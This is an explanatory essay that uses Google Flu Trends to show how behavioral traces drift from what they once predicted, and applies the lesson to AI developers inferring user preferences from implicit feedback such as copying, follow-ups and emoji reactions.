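# When Behavioral Traces Stop Tracking What They Once Predicted: Google Flu Trends and the Inference of Human Preferences

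## How a behavioral trace becomes a measurement

Google Flu Trends was a web service that estimated how much influenza was circulating from people's Google searches between November 2008 and August 2015. Its estimates stayed close to the official figures for some years, then diverged from them for long stretches. Its general method was to take a record that people leave while doing something else, work out how that record varies with the thing one wants to know, and use the record to estimate it. Companies that build AI systems now use the same method to infer what their users want from clicks, copied answers, edits that users keep and conversations that users continue.

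A cook who wants to know whether guests like a new dish can look at the plates that come back to the kitchen. The leftovers are a *behavioral trace* (some writers say "behavioral exhaust"), a record of behavior that people leave as a by-product of doing something else. The *target* is whether the guests liked the dish, which the cook cannot see. The cook's estimate depends on a *link*, a statistical relation between trace and target. Here, the link is that people who like a dish tend to finish it. The cook can check the estimate against a *reference*, a separate measurement of the target, such as asking every tenth table what they thought of the dish. Without a reference, the cook cannot tell whether clean plates still mean that guests like the dish or only that the portions are smaller.

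Behavioral traces appeal to anyone who needs a measurement because they are cheap, plentiful and immediately available, and collecting them doesn't require asking anyone a question. *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik's textbook on digital social research, explains where such data come from in section 2.2, "Big data". Researchers used to create most of their data for research, but companies and governments now produce huge amounts for other purposes, such as running a service, and researchers repurpose them. Section 2.5, "Conclusion", lists three properties that usually make such data helpful for research. They are big, always on, and "nonreactive", which means that people do not behave differently because they are being measured. The section also lists seven properties that usually hurt research, two of which bear directly on the flu case: the data drift over time, and the system that records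 the behavior also shapes it.

### The official figure

Google trained its flu model on data that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US national public health agency, already collected. Each week, health care providers in CDC's ILINet network report how many patients they saw and how many of those had *influenza-like illness*, or ILI. Providers identify ILI by symptoms alone, namely a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or a sore throat. According to CDC's *Overview of Influenza Surveillance in the United States*, the network had about 2,400 providers in 50 states in the 2008–09 season, with about 1,300 sites reporting in any one week. CDC weights their reports by state population and publishes the percentage of visits due to ILI.

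That percentage does not measure how many people have flu, because another infection that causes fever and a cough can count as ILI, while a flu patient who stays home is not counted. According to the same overview, the data can show whether flu activity is rising or falling but not how many people have become ill. The definition of ILI has also changed. In 2008 it excluded patients whose symptoms had a known cause other than influenza. CDC dropped that exclusion starting with the 2021–22 season, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, and about 4,000 providers now report to the network each week.

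The weakness that interested Google was delay. A reporting week ran from Sunday to Saturday, CDC asked for the counts by the following Tuesday afternoon, and it published on Friday. So the newest official figure was six days old when it came out and thirteen days old just before the next one replaced it. It was also provisional. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) notes that some providers report late, and that a week's figure settles no sooner than two or three weeks after the week ends. Searches reach Google's servers as people type them, and Google Flu Trends used them to offer a *nowcast*, an estimate of the present value of something whose official figure comes out later.

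### How Google built the model

*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how a team from Google and the CDC turned search counts into a measurement. They started with weekly counts of the 50 million most common search queries in the United States between 2003 and 2008, kept separately for each state. A query meant an exact string of words, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" were two different queries. The team then divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place and week, so that the result, called the query fraction, would not grow merely because people search more every year.

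The program tested each of the 50 million queries separately, without prior information about which ones concerned flu, as a predictor of the ILI percentage in each of the nine regions for which CDC published figures. The training data were 128 weeks between September 2003 and March 2007, all within flu seasons because CDC gave no regional figures for the rest of the year. For each query and region, the program fitted a line to 96 of these weeks and checked its estimates against the other 32, repeating this until every week had been held out once. Each query's score was the average of the resulting 36 correlations, four per region, after a standard transformation. In all, the program fitted 450 million models. Using nine regions reduced the risk of selecting a query by chance, because a query that happens to rise and fall with flu in one region is much less likely to do so in all nine.

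Next the team chose how many of the top-scoring queries to keep. They added up the fractions for different numbers of queries and tested how well each sum predicted weeks not used in the fit. The top 45 queries predicted best. Further down the list were queries about things that merely happen in winter. "High school basketball" was a topic among the top 100, and the fit fell steeply when query 81, "oscar nominations", was added.

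The team classified none of the 45 queries as unrelated to influenza, compared with 19 of the next 55. The largest topic among the 45 was complications of flu, with 11 queries and more than a third of the search volume. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) gives examples from the model, including the misspelling "pnumonia" and the query "symptoms of bronchitis". So a good part of what the model counted as flu searching was about illnesses that tend to accompany flu, rather than flu itself. The selection procedure could not separate the two because it ranked queries only by correlation.

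The last step joined the 45 queries to the ILI percentage with a single equation:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

Here P is the share of doctor visits due to ILI, Q is the share of all searches that belong to the 45 queries, and ε is the error. The function logit(p), or *log-odds*, is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A share of 5% has odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053, and log-odds of −2.94. A share of 50% has log-odds of 0, and one of 95% has log-odds of +2.94. The model uses log-odds because they can take any value, while a share must lie between 0 and 1. A straight line on the log-odds scale therefore never predicts a percentage below 0 or above 100.

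Leaving out the error and undoing the logarithms gives an equivalent form that is easier to read:

P/(1 − P) = e^β₀ × [Q/(1 − Q)]^β₁

When a share is small, its odds nearly equal the share itself, so the ILI percentage is roughly a constant times the query share raised to the power β₁. If β₁ were exactly 1, doubling the share of flu-related searches would mean about twice the share of ILI visits. The flu model's link consists of a list of 45 queries and two numbers. The team estimated the two numbers once, from 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions), and used the same pair everywhere.

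They then tested the model on 42 later weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, that they had not used in any earlier step. The estimates correlated with CDC's figures at 0.97 on average, and at 0.92 in the worst region. Used live, the model indicated on March 3, 2008 that ILI in the mid-Atlantic states had peaked in the eighth week of the year, and CDC's data later confirmed this.

This is strong but limited evidence. A correlation shows whether two curves rise and fall together, but not whether their values match, which is why Cook and colleagues later reported the size of the errors as well. The evidence also covers only 42 weeks of flu season, little more than one winter. One person's searches would have been useless because many people look up flu symptoms without having any. Ginsberg and colleagues stress that the correlations are meaningful only across large populations.

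Google announced the service on November 11, 2008. In *How we help track flu trends* (2008), published the next day, Google said it hoped health professionals and the public would use the estimates to prepare for the season. The inventors meant the service to supplement CDC's surveillance, not replace it. By 2011 it covered 28 countries. Google explained in 2014 that engineers retrained the original model just once a year and used CDC's figures only for that training, never during the season. The model's link between searches and flu therefore stayed fixed between trainings, even if people's search behavior changed. In August 2015 the company stopped publishing current estimates. Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced that it would pass its search data to research groups, including CDC's influenza division, so that they could build their own models.

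### From searches to preferences

Chatbot users could say what they think of each answer, but few do. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make people less satisfied. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also calls direct requests disruptive and looks for feedback in ordinary conversation logs instead. Such evidence is called *implicit feedback*, meaning traces that developers use to judge whether a person liked an output, as opposed to ratings the person gives on request.

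Two companies have described how they use behavioral traces in working products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on the AI characters that people chat with on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) covers Composer, a model that edits code in the programming tool Cursor. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), several of them at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, work on the theory in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, using copying as their standard example.

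| Trace | What developers take it to indicate | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation within ten minutes | The answer was engaging | Nie and colleagues |
| The user adds a "love", thumbs-up or thumbs-down emoji | The answer was good, or poor | Nie and colleagues |
| The user copies, clicks on or shares the answer | The answer was useful or attractive | Wang and colleagues |
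| The model's edit stays in the user's code | The edit was right | Jackson and colleagues |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | The answer failed | Jackson and colleagues |
| The mouse pointer and the eyes move over the text | The reader was interested | Chang and colleagues |

Emoji reactions are a borderline case under the definition. A user who taps a heart means it as a judgment, but nobody asked for one, and most users never leave a reaction.

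A log of such events covers only answers that users have already seen. To judge a new answer, developers train a *reward model*: a model that takes in a request and an answer and returns a number, which is supposed to be higher the more people would like that answer. The usual training material is not traces but comparisons, in which paid annotators look at two answers and pick the better one. Meta's main reward model is of this type. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

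σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts log-odds into a probability, so the difference between the two scores is the log-odds that a person picks A. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being picked, and a score 2.94 higher for A gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the answers annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

Behavioral traces can replace the annotators. For most of the signals in its logs, Meta's team trained a model to predict whether the event would follow, such as the user writing back within ten minutes, given the conversation so far and the latest answer. The model learns from millions of past cases in which the logs show what happened. Once it predicts well, developers can run it on an answer no user has seen and treat a high probability of continuing as a sign of a good answer, which means using a forecast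 of behavior as an estimate of what people want.

Developers then use the score to train the chat model through *reinforcement learning*. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chat model's internal numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers often add a penalty that limits how much the chat model changes during this training.

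Cursor runs a fast version of this cycle. It collects users' responses to the current model, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests the update, and can ship the result as often as every five hours. When Jackson and colleagues compared versions on live users, edits persisted 2.28% more and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Meta has been more cautious. Its team found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering and kept annotators' comparisons as the primary reward. The only user signals it ended up using were predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up, which helped select training examples.

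### What the log leaves out

Wang and colleagues write the relation between a trace and a preference as a product:

Y = Y* × T

Y is the logged behavior, 1 if the user copied the answer and 0 if not. Y* is the preference, 1 if the user was satisfied. T is 1 if the user is someone who, in this situation, copies answers they are satisfied with. Y is 1 only when Y* and T are both 1. If Y is 0, the user may have disliked the answer, or liked it and just read it.

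The *propensity* is the probability that a person in a given state leaves the trace, and it varies a good deal with the situation. People copy satisfying answers to factual questions into their notes, but hardly anyone copies a reply from a friendly chat, however pleasant. Suppose that 60% of answers satisfy users in both settings, and that only satisfied users copy, 50% of the time after factual questions and 5% of the time in chat. The copying rates will be 30% and 3%. A reward model that treats copying as a direct measure of satisfaction would rate the factual answers ten times as high, although users were equally happy with both. Researchers can't recover the satisfaction rate from the log alone, because a 30% copying rate fits both 60% satisfaction with a propensity of 50% and 100% satisfaction with a propensity of 30%. Distinguishing between these requires an assumption about propensity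 or a reference measurement.

The flu model took a behavioral trace, searches, as input and was fitted to reproduce the CDC's percentage, so the fitting itself measured the link between them. During the flu season, the CDC then published a new figure every Friday, and anyone could compare it with Google's. A model of user signals instead takes the text of an answer as input and learns to predict a trace, such as copying. Developers assume a relationship between copying and liking, but the model could predict copying perfectly without anyone having measured that relationship.

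How much this matters depends on the developer's goal. Meta's team names engagement as its goal, and a company can measure engagement directly by giving two groups of users different models and comparing how much they chat. That comparison serves as a reference for engagement. Someone who wants to know whether the characters give people what they want has to treat engagement as another trace.

Researchers can measure the link between a behavioral trace and preference if they pay people to state their preferences. Chang and colleagues had paid online workers choose between pairs of answers while software recorded their mouse movements and, through a webcam, their gaze. Reward models predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time from the text alone, where chance is 50%, and 64% of the time when mouse and gaze features were added. But the mouse followed the eyes closely only on medium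 and long answers, where readers had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll, so part of the link depended on the page's design. The result also came from a single study of 59 people. Wang and colleagues, who propose a way to estimate preference and propensity together, tested it on collections of rated answers by hiding the ratings and simulating which answers users would have copied. A real log of copied answers has no such ratings to check the estimates against, and no agency publishes weekly figures on the percentage of satisfied users.

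## What drift is and when it is silent

Suppose the share of answers that users copy falls from 30% to 21% within a month. Users may like the answers less, but the company may also have moved the copy button, gained many users who rarely copy anything, or sampled too few answers for the difference to mean much. Some notation helps tell these cases apart.

As in the copying example, Y* is 1 for people in the state one wants to count, which can now also be having the flu, and Y is 1 for people who leave the trace. The rate at which the trace turns up is then

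r = s × p + (1 − s) × q

Here s = P(Y* = 1) is the share of people in the state, p = P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1) is the propensity, and q = P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0) is the probability that someone not in the state leaves the trace. (The bar means "given that".) The link consists of p and q, and an analyst who knows both can calculate s from r.

*Drift* is a change in the link over time:

P₁(Y | Y*, X) ≠ P₂(Y | Y*, X)

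P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities in an earlier and a later period, and X stands for the circumstances the analyst records, such as the region or the kind of request. If a company moves its copy button and satisfied users now copy 35% of the time instead of 50%, that is drift, because p has changed.

In a made-up example, 2% of people have flu in a given week, 30% of them search for flu, and so do 1% of the healthy. The search rate is 1.58%, and most of the searchers are healthy. If alarming news then doubles q, the search rate among the healthy, to 2%, the overall rate rises to 2.56%. Anyone still using the old link will conclude that 5.4% of people are ill, although the true share is still 2%. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people, or a recall of a popular cold remedy, could inflate the estimates in this way. Drift can also make estimates too low. Cook and colleagues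 found that during the 2009 pandemic the query "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the official figure, while "symptoms of bronchitis" fell well below the level that its old relation to the figure implied.

### Noise, bias and real change

*Random noise* makes a measured rate vary even when the underlying probabilities are the same in both periods, P₁(Y, Y*, X) = P₂(Y, Y*, X). If the true copying rate is 30% and a company looks at 1,000 answers, the measured rate will fall between about 27% and 33% nineteen times out of twenty. With 50 answers, the range is about 17% to 43%, so a reading of 21% could be due to noise alone. Collecting more data reduces noise but does not reduce drift. In the flu model, the error term ε covers noise, such as a week in which a few more healthy people than usual happened to look up bronchitis.

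A *constant bias* is an error by the same factor, or by the same fixed amount, in every period. In the first case, if ŝ is the estimate of s and E(ŝ) is its average over many samples, then E(ŝ) = c × s, with the same c ≠ 1 throughout. If half of all ILI cases were always something other than flu, a model that reproduced the ILI figure would overstate flu by a factor of two every week. A developer who counts every uncopied answer as a failure will report 30% satisfaction when the truth is 60%, and will be wrong by the same factor next month if the propensity is still 50%. Such an estimate gets the level wrong but can still show whether things are improving, a comparison that drift makes unreliable.

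In *covariate shift*, who or what the analyst observes changes, so P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X), while P(Y, Y* | X) stays the same. The users in the earlier example copy 30% of factual answers and 3% of chat replies, though they like both equally. If chat grows from half of the traffic to four fifths, the overall copying rate drops from 16.5% to 8.4%, though nobody has changed their habits or their opinion. In the case of flu, the age of the patients can shift in this way. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) point out in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that the 2009 pandemic struck unusually young people, and that an adult may search on behalf of a sick child. If families with sick children search differently from sick adults, a change in the mix of patients changes the average even though each group behaves as before.

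The line between covariate shift and drift therefore depends on what the analyst records. A company that logs the kind of request can calculate a separate copying rate for chat and correct for the growth in chat requests. A company that doesn't will see the average propensity fall from 27.5% to 14% for no visible reason, which for that company is drift. Google's flu estimates did not include patients' ages, so Google could not have made a similar correction for age.

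A *real change in the target*, which the measurement is supposed to detect, occurs when P₁(Y*) ≠ P₂(Y*) but P(Y | Y*, X) stays the same. According to Olson and colleagues, ILI accounted for 2.7% of US doctor visits at the peak of the pandemic's spring wave and 7.7% at the peak of its autumn wave. For preferences, a company might release a worse model that lowers the share of satisfied users from 60% to 42%, while satisfied users still copy half of the time. Machine-learning researchers call this prior probability shift, as in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), or label shift, as in *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025).

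These researchers often define drift in the opposite direction, as a change in the outcome given the inputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, defines "concept drift" this way. For a model that infers preferences from traces, that means a change in P(Y* | Y). But a real change in the target can also alter this probability. If 60% of users are satisfied and half of them copy the answer, 43% of uncopied answers come from satisfied users. If satisfaction falls to 42% and satisfied users still copy half the time, the figure is 27%. A missing copy is now stronger evidence of dissatisfaction, though satisfied users behave just as before. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) uses the term even more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. Defining drift by how a state produces a trace, P(Y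 | Y*, X), separates a real fall in satisfaction from a change in the measuring instrument.

Webb and colleagues also give terms for how a drift unfolds. Its *magnitude* is the distance between the probabilities at the start and at the end, its *duration* is the time between, and its *path length* is the total distance covered on the way. A new button causes an abrupt drift overnight. A drift that soon reverses is a "blip". *The Effectiveness of U.S. Public Health Surveillance Systems for Situational Awareness* reports that US searches for "swine flu" rose from almost nothing in mid-April 2009 to their peak in the week ending May 2, amid repeated announcements from health agencies, and fell off by the end of May. If a propensity sinks from 50% to 35% in spring and recovers by winter, the drift's magnitude over the year is zero, but its path length is not. A company that checks its link every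 January would find nothing wrong, even though it had misread behavior for most of the year.

### Preference times propensity

In the model of Wang and colleagues, dissatisfied users never copy. That sets q to zero, so the copying rate is the share satisfied times the propensity:

r = s × p

Wang and colleagues sort answers into four groups, which they call latent because the log does not show which group an uncopied answer belongs to. The last column gives each group's share when satisfaction is 60%, propensity is 50%, and the inclination to copy is unrelated to satisfaction.

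| Group | Satisfied | Inclined to copy | Copied | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 30% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 30% |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 20% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 20% |

Three of the four groups look identical in the log. Users did not copy 70% of the answers, but that includes the 30% of all answers that users liked and didn't copy. If a reward model is trained to treat every uncopied answer as a bad example, three in seven of those examples are mislabeled. Medical records have the same problem, as Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) note in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. A record lists a disease only if the patient went to a doctor, so a missing diagnosis doesn't mean that the patient is healthy.

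Suppose a developer surveys users once and finds that 60% are satisfied and that satisfied users copy half the time. From then on, the developer estimates satisfaction by dividing the copying rate by 0.5.

| What happens | Truly satisfied | Propensity | Copying rate | Inferred satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 0.50 | 30% | 60% |
| A new button makes copying harder | 60% | 0.35 | 21% | 42% |
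| The answers get worse | 42% | 0.50 | 21% | 42% |
| The answers get worse and copying gets easier | 50% | 0.60 | 30% | 60% |

The new button and the worse answers produce the same log. A developer who sees 21% might mistake the button's effect for worse answers and withdraw a good model, or blame the button when the answers did get worse. In the last row, the developer sees no change because the propensity has risen just enough to offset a ten-point drop in satisfaction.

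If only satisfied users copy, a copying rate of 30% means that between 30% and 100% of users are satisfied. The copying rate alone can't narrow that range. More months of data won't help, because each month adds one equation, r = s × p, where r is the copying rate, and two unknowns, the share of users who are satisfied (s) and the share of satisfied users who copy (p).

### Can an estimator separate the two?

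Wang and colleagues designed their method, ImplicitRM, to estimate both factors from the log. A language model turns each request and answer into a list of numbers. From this list, one small neural network estimates the probability that the user is satisfied, and another the probability that the user is inclined to act. In each round of training, the program uses the current estimates to calculate the probability that each answer belongs to each of the four groups. A copied answer certainly belongs to the positive and active group, while for an uncopied answer the program divides the probability among the other three. It then adjusts both networks to fit these probabilities better.

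The method assumes that a copy always means satisfaction, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people misclick. It also assumes that, for a given request and answer, the inclination to copy is independent of whether the user is satisfied. The main theorem is that, if these assumptions hold and the group probabilities are correct, the training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the one a developer would use if all preferences were known.

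That last condition assumes much of what one would like to prove, because the program calculates the group probabilities from its own estimates. Take answers of a single kind, and let a and b be the current estimates of satisfaction and propensity, with a × b equal to the observed copying rate r. Copied answers count as satisfied, and each uncopied answer counts in proportion to its probability of being positive and passive. Leaving aside a small smoothing constant, the updated estimate of satisfaction is

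r + (1 − r) × a(1 − b)/(1 − ab) = r + a − ab = a

So the estimate doesn't change, whatever a is. At a copying rate of 21%, the procedure fits the data equally well with 60% satisfaction and a propensity of 0.35, or with 42% and 0.5. If it returns one pair more often in practice, that is because of the starting values and the shape of the networks, not the users' behavior.

Wang and colleagues simulated users on three collections of rated answers. A user acted with probability 1 if the hidden rating was favorable and 0.5 if it wasn't, and the team then added or removed traces at random to reach a chosen propensity. Their method's estimates accounted for 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the hidden ratings, against 12%, 15% and 55% for a model that treated every uncopied answer as a failure. This is good evidence that treating missing traces as dislikes makes estimates less accurate. But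 the experiment did not test the method against drift, because the propensity never changed over time and the simulated chance of acting depended only on the hidden rating, so satisfying chat replies and satisfying factual answers were equally likely to leave a trace.

Web search researchers have studied the same problem for longer. Users click a result only if they notice it and find it relevant, so the click rate is again a product of two factors. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) describes the two estimation problems as symmetric, because inferring either factor from clicks requires knowing the other. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, point out that multiplying one factor by any number n and dividing the other by n leaves every click rate unchanged. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, show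 a similar ambiguity in models that add the two factors on the log-odds scale. If each result always appears in the same position, infinitely many pairs of values for the two factors fit the clicks equally well.

Extra assumptions or extra variation can separate propensity from preference. Bekker and colleagues argue that the propensity must depend on fewer features than the preference does. If any answer can have any propensity, nobody can tell a neglected good answer from a bad one. ImplicitRM's two networks use the same features, so the method does not impose this condition. Another assumption is that some recognizable kind of answer satisfies everyone. The copying rate for those answers would then equal their propensity.

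For search results, variation in position can help separate a page's relevance from the effect of where it appears. If the search engine shows the same page sometimes in first place and sometimes in third, the ratio of its two click rates gives the ratio of the two positions' propensities, the chances that users look at each position. Chen and colleagues prove that relevance is recoverable, up to one common factor, if and only if such shared pages connect all the positions, directly or through other positions. Hager and colleagues show that similar pages in different positions can be enough if relevance varies smoothly with the pages' features.

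A common factor is harmless when a search engine only has to pick the better of two pages, but it matters a great deal when someone wants to know whether users are happier than they were last year. Each month is then like a position in the search results, with its own unknown propensity. Comparing two months requires answers that people liked equally in both, but whether people still like the same answers is part of what we are trying to measure.

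### Silence depends on the check

Drift is *silent* when the checks in use do not reveal it, so the same drift can be silent under one check and obvious under another. Olson and colleagues found that in the 2012–13 flu season, Google's national estimates had a high R² with the CDC's figures, 0.90, where R² is the share of the variation in one series that a straight line drawn from the other accounts for. Yet Google's estimate of how far flu activity rose above its normal baseline that season was 2.68 times the CDC's. R², like a correlation, does not show whether the levels match, but comparing the levels directly would have revealed the gap at once.

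Comparing levels requires a reference. Without one, a monitor can only look at the model's inputs and outputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why that can't be enough. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic calculated from them, however much the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. When the study simulated such changes in two domains, every indicator it tracked moved by exactly zero. Similarly, in the last row of the copying example, if a company logs only whether users copied, the rate stays at 30% and a monitor has nothing to detect.

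A change in the rate is easier to see but hard to interpret. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* notes that developers can observe a shift in a model's predictions without knowing any true outcomes, but the shift alone does not show that the predictions have become worse. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that every method of estimating a model's accuracy on new data without true outcomes depends on an assumption about what kind of change has occurred. The same data can imply one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift. The company can see copying fall to 21%, but if drift caused the fall and the company reads it as dissatisfaction, it has missed the drift.

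### An argument that inferred preferences will drift silently

The case for expecting trouble with inferred preferences rests on four premises.

1. The link between a trace and a preference depends on circumstances, such as the design of the page and the task at hand.
2. Those circumstances change, often because the operator (the company running the system) changes them.
3. The system acts on the preferences that developers infer, and its actions alter the behavior that they read next.
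4. Nobody has a timely and independent reference for the preference.

Therefore estimates of what users want will drift, and the drift will be silent.

Changing circumstances are enough to cause drift, unless their effects on the propensity happen to cancel out. The drift is silent because there is no reference to check against. Feedback from the system's own actions isn't necessary for drift, but it makes drift likely even when the outside world doesn't change. Estimating how fast or how large the drift will be requires evidence beyond this argument.

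The premise that a trace depends on circumstances would be false if people in the same state left the trace equally often, whatever the screen looked like and whatever they were doing. It would also be false if the trace were itself the target, as when a company wants engagement and measures engagement. Developers can weaken the premise by recording more. If they log the type of request and the version of the button, and know the propensity for each combination, a change in the mix of combinations becomes covariate shift, which they can adjust for. They can't adjust for circumstances that have never occurred before.

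The second premise would fail only if the product, its users and their tasks all stayed the same. Cursor is far from meeting that condition, since it can ship a new model every five hours. An operator can at least measure the effect of its own changes by leaving some randomly chosen users with the old button. If they still copy 30% of answers while everyone else copies 21%, the new button caused the drop. If both groups fall to 21%, the button didn't cause it, and the operator still has to find out whether satisfaction fell or some outside event made everyone copy less.

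The third premise fails if the developers study the log but never use it to change the product. If they do use it, the last row of the copying example looks less like a coincidence. A company that trains its model to raise the copying rate, and withdraws any version that lowers it, will tend to keep the rate from falling. It can do so by making answers better or by making them easier to copy, and either change supports the rate equally well. Hager and colleagues find another route in web search, where a ranking system's past choices of what to show where can amplify the errors of a click model that doesn't match how people really click. Those choices do no harm if the click model has the right form and enough variation to learn from.

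For flu, the fourth premise was false, because the CDC's weekly figures served as a reference. Those figures were not fully independent, however. Cook and colleagues observe that they depend both on how much flu there is and on how readily ill people see a doctor. A news scare can raise searches and doctor visits together. For preferences, the premise would be false if an operator regularly asked a random sample of users about answers they had just received, got replies from nearly all of them, and had good reason to think that the circumstances that changed copying did not also change the replies.

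## Links learned from too little history

Drift is a change in a link that once held. An estimate can also fail because the link never existed, or existed only in the circumstances the analyst observed. A model *overfits* when it learns patterns in its training data that do not recur in new data. The risk rises as the analyst tries more candidate explanations, and falls as there are more independent observations that could rule them out.

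Google tested 50 million queries against 1,152 data points, one for each of nine regions in each of 128 weeks. Those points held less evidence than their number suggests, because most of them partly repeated others. One week's ILI percentage is close to the previous week's, and a national epidemic raises the figures in all nine regions at roughly the same time. The 128 weeks also covered only four winters, and the data for the last one ended in March.

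A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves for coincidence. Suppose that each winter's epidemic amounts to about five independent observations: when it starts, how fast it grows, when it peaks, how high, and when it ends. Four winters then supply 20. For two unrelated series of n independent, normally distributed observations, the chance that their correlation exceeds r equals the chance that a value from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds

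t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With n = 20 independent points, an unrelated query has about a 1 in 87,000 chance of correlating with flu above 0.8 (t = 5.66). Among 50 million unrelated queries, about 570 would do so, and the best would reach about 0.9. If all 1,152 points were independent, the best would reach only about 0.16. The figure of 20 is a guess, and probably low, because the regions' epidemics differ somewhat and Google's program scored every query in each region. Still, adding regions helps much less than adding winters would.

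Shared timing makes the problem worse because it can produce a high correlation without any luck. The calculation assumes that unrelated queries wander at random, but many, such as searches for high school basketball, rise every winter. If a common seasonal curve accounts for a share a of the variation in ILI and a share b of the variation in a query, and the rest of each is independent, the two will correlate at √(a × b). If both shares are 80%, the correlation is 0.8.

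Such a query can be detected only by comparing winters, because the basketball season comes at the same time every year while the date of the flu peak moves. Olson and colleagues put the national peak in the last week of December in 2003–04 and in the sixth week of the year in 2004–05. Four winters of data provide only four peak dates to compare with the basketball season.

The cutoff at 45 queries kept basketball out of the final model. But among the next 55 queries, those that Ginsberg and colleagues classed as unrelated to flu made up more than half of the search volume. Many of the 45 queries in the model concerned other things that come with winter, such as strep throat and antibiotics. Critics later described the original model as part flu detector, part winter detector.

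### The pandemic of 2009

In the spring of 2009 a new influenza virus, A(H1N1), spread from Mexico to the United States and around the world, causing a U.S. flu epidemic outside winter. The original model's data included only seasonal outbreaks, so, as Cook and colleagues acknowledge, nobody had been able to test it on any other kind. On September 24, 2009, Google launched an updated model trained on the old data plus ILINet figures from March 29 to September 13.

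During the first wave, from late March to early August, the original model's estimates correlated with ILINet at 0.29 and the updated model's at 0.95. The updated model had been trained on data from those same weeks, so its 0.95 measures fit rather than forecasting accuracy. The second wave, from August to December, allows a fairer comparison because most of it came after the training data ended. The correlations were then 0.92 for the original model and 0.985 for the update, but the original model's root mean square error, a measure of the typical weekly miss, was 2.3 percentage points, up from 0.6 before the pandemic. The updated model's error was 0.7.

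The engineers had largely replaced the old link between searches and flu. The original model used about 40 queries and the updated one about 160, and they shared only 11. Those 11 made up 11% of the original model's search volume, so the update dropped the queries behind the other 89%.

| Topic of the query | Share of volume, original model | Share of volume, updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Complication of flu ("pnumonia") | 42% | 6% |
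| Related disease ("strep throat") | 16% | under 1% |
| Antibiotic ("amoxicillin") | 12% | 0% |
| Cold or flu remedy ("robitussin") | 12% | 4% |
| Symptoms of a complication ("symptoms of bronchitis") | 6% | 11% |
| Specific flu symptom ("fever") | 6% | 39% |
| General flu symptoms ("early signs of the flu") | 2% | 30% |
| Term for influenza ("influenza a") | under 1% | 3% |

Searches about the symptoms of flu itself made up 8% of the search volume in the original model and 69% in the update. The word "flu" appeared in 14% of the original model's queries and 72% of the update's.

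Cook and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the original model's low estimates. People searched less for complications of flu, and the model relied heavily on those searches. People who fall ill in spring may also search with different words from people who fall ill in winter. People with mild symptoms may have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would have raised the official figure but not the number of searches. This last explanation fits the spring better than the autumn, because the evidence that Cook and colleagues cite suggests that sick people were less quick to seek care in the second wave, when the original model's errors were larger.

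The failure looks worse at smaller scales. Olson and colleagues compared the original model with official figures for the country, the Mid-Atlantic states and New York City. They also calculated excess ILI during the spring wave by adding up, week by week, the percentage points above the level expected without an epidemic.

| Area | R² in the weeks used for fitting | R² in later weeks | Spring 2009 excess, official | Spring 2009 excess, original model |
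|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Mid-Atlantic | 0.79 | 0.27 | 27.2 | 0.6 |
| New York City | 0.89 | 0.03 | 55.5 | 1.3 |

In New York City, ILI reached 14.3% of emergency department visits in the peak week, while the model's highest estimate was 1.4%. Part of that gap arises because the city's figures cover emergency departments rather than doctors' offices, and the model's estimates were for all of New York State. The national and regional rows don't have these mismatches, and the model still registered only 2 or 3% of the excess.

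Olson and colleagues report a national R² of 0.91 for the first wave, but the correlation of 0.29 in Cook and colleagues corresponds to an R² of 0.08. The choice of weeks probably explains the difference. Cook and colleagues left out the two weeks of heaviest news coverage, around the start of May, and Olson and colleagues kept them. A single spike shared by both series can produce a high correlation, even if it is tiny in one of them.

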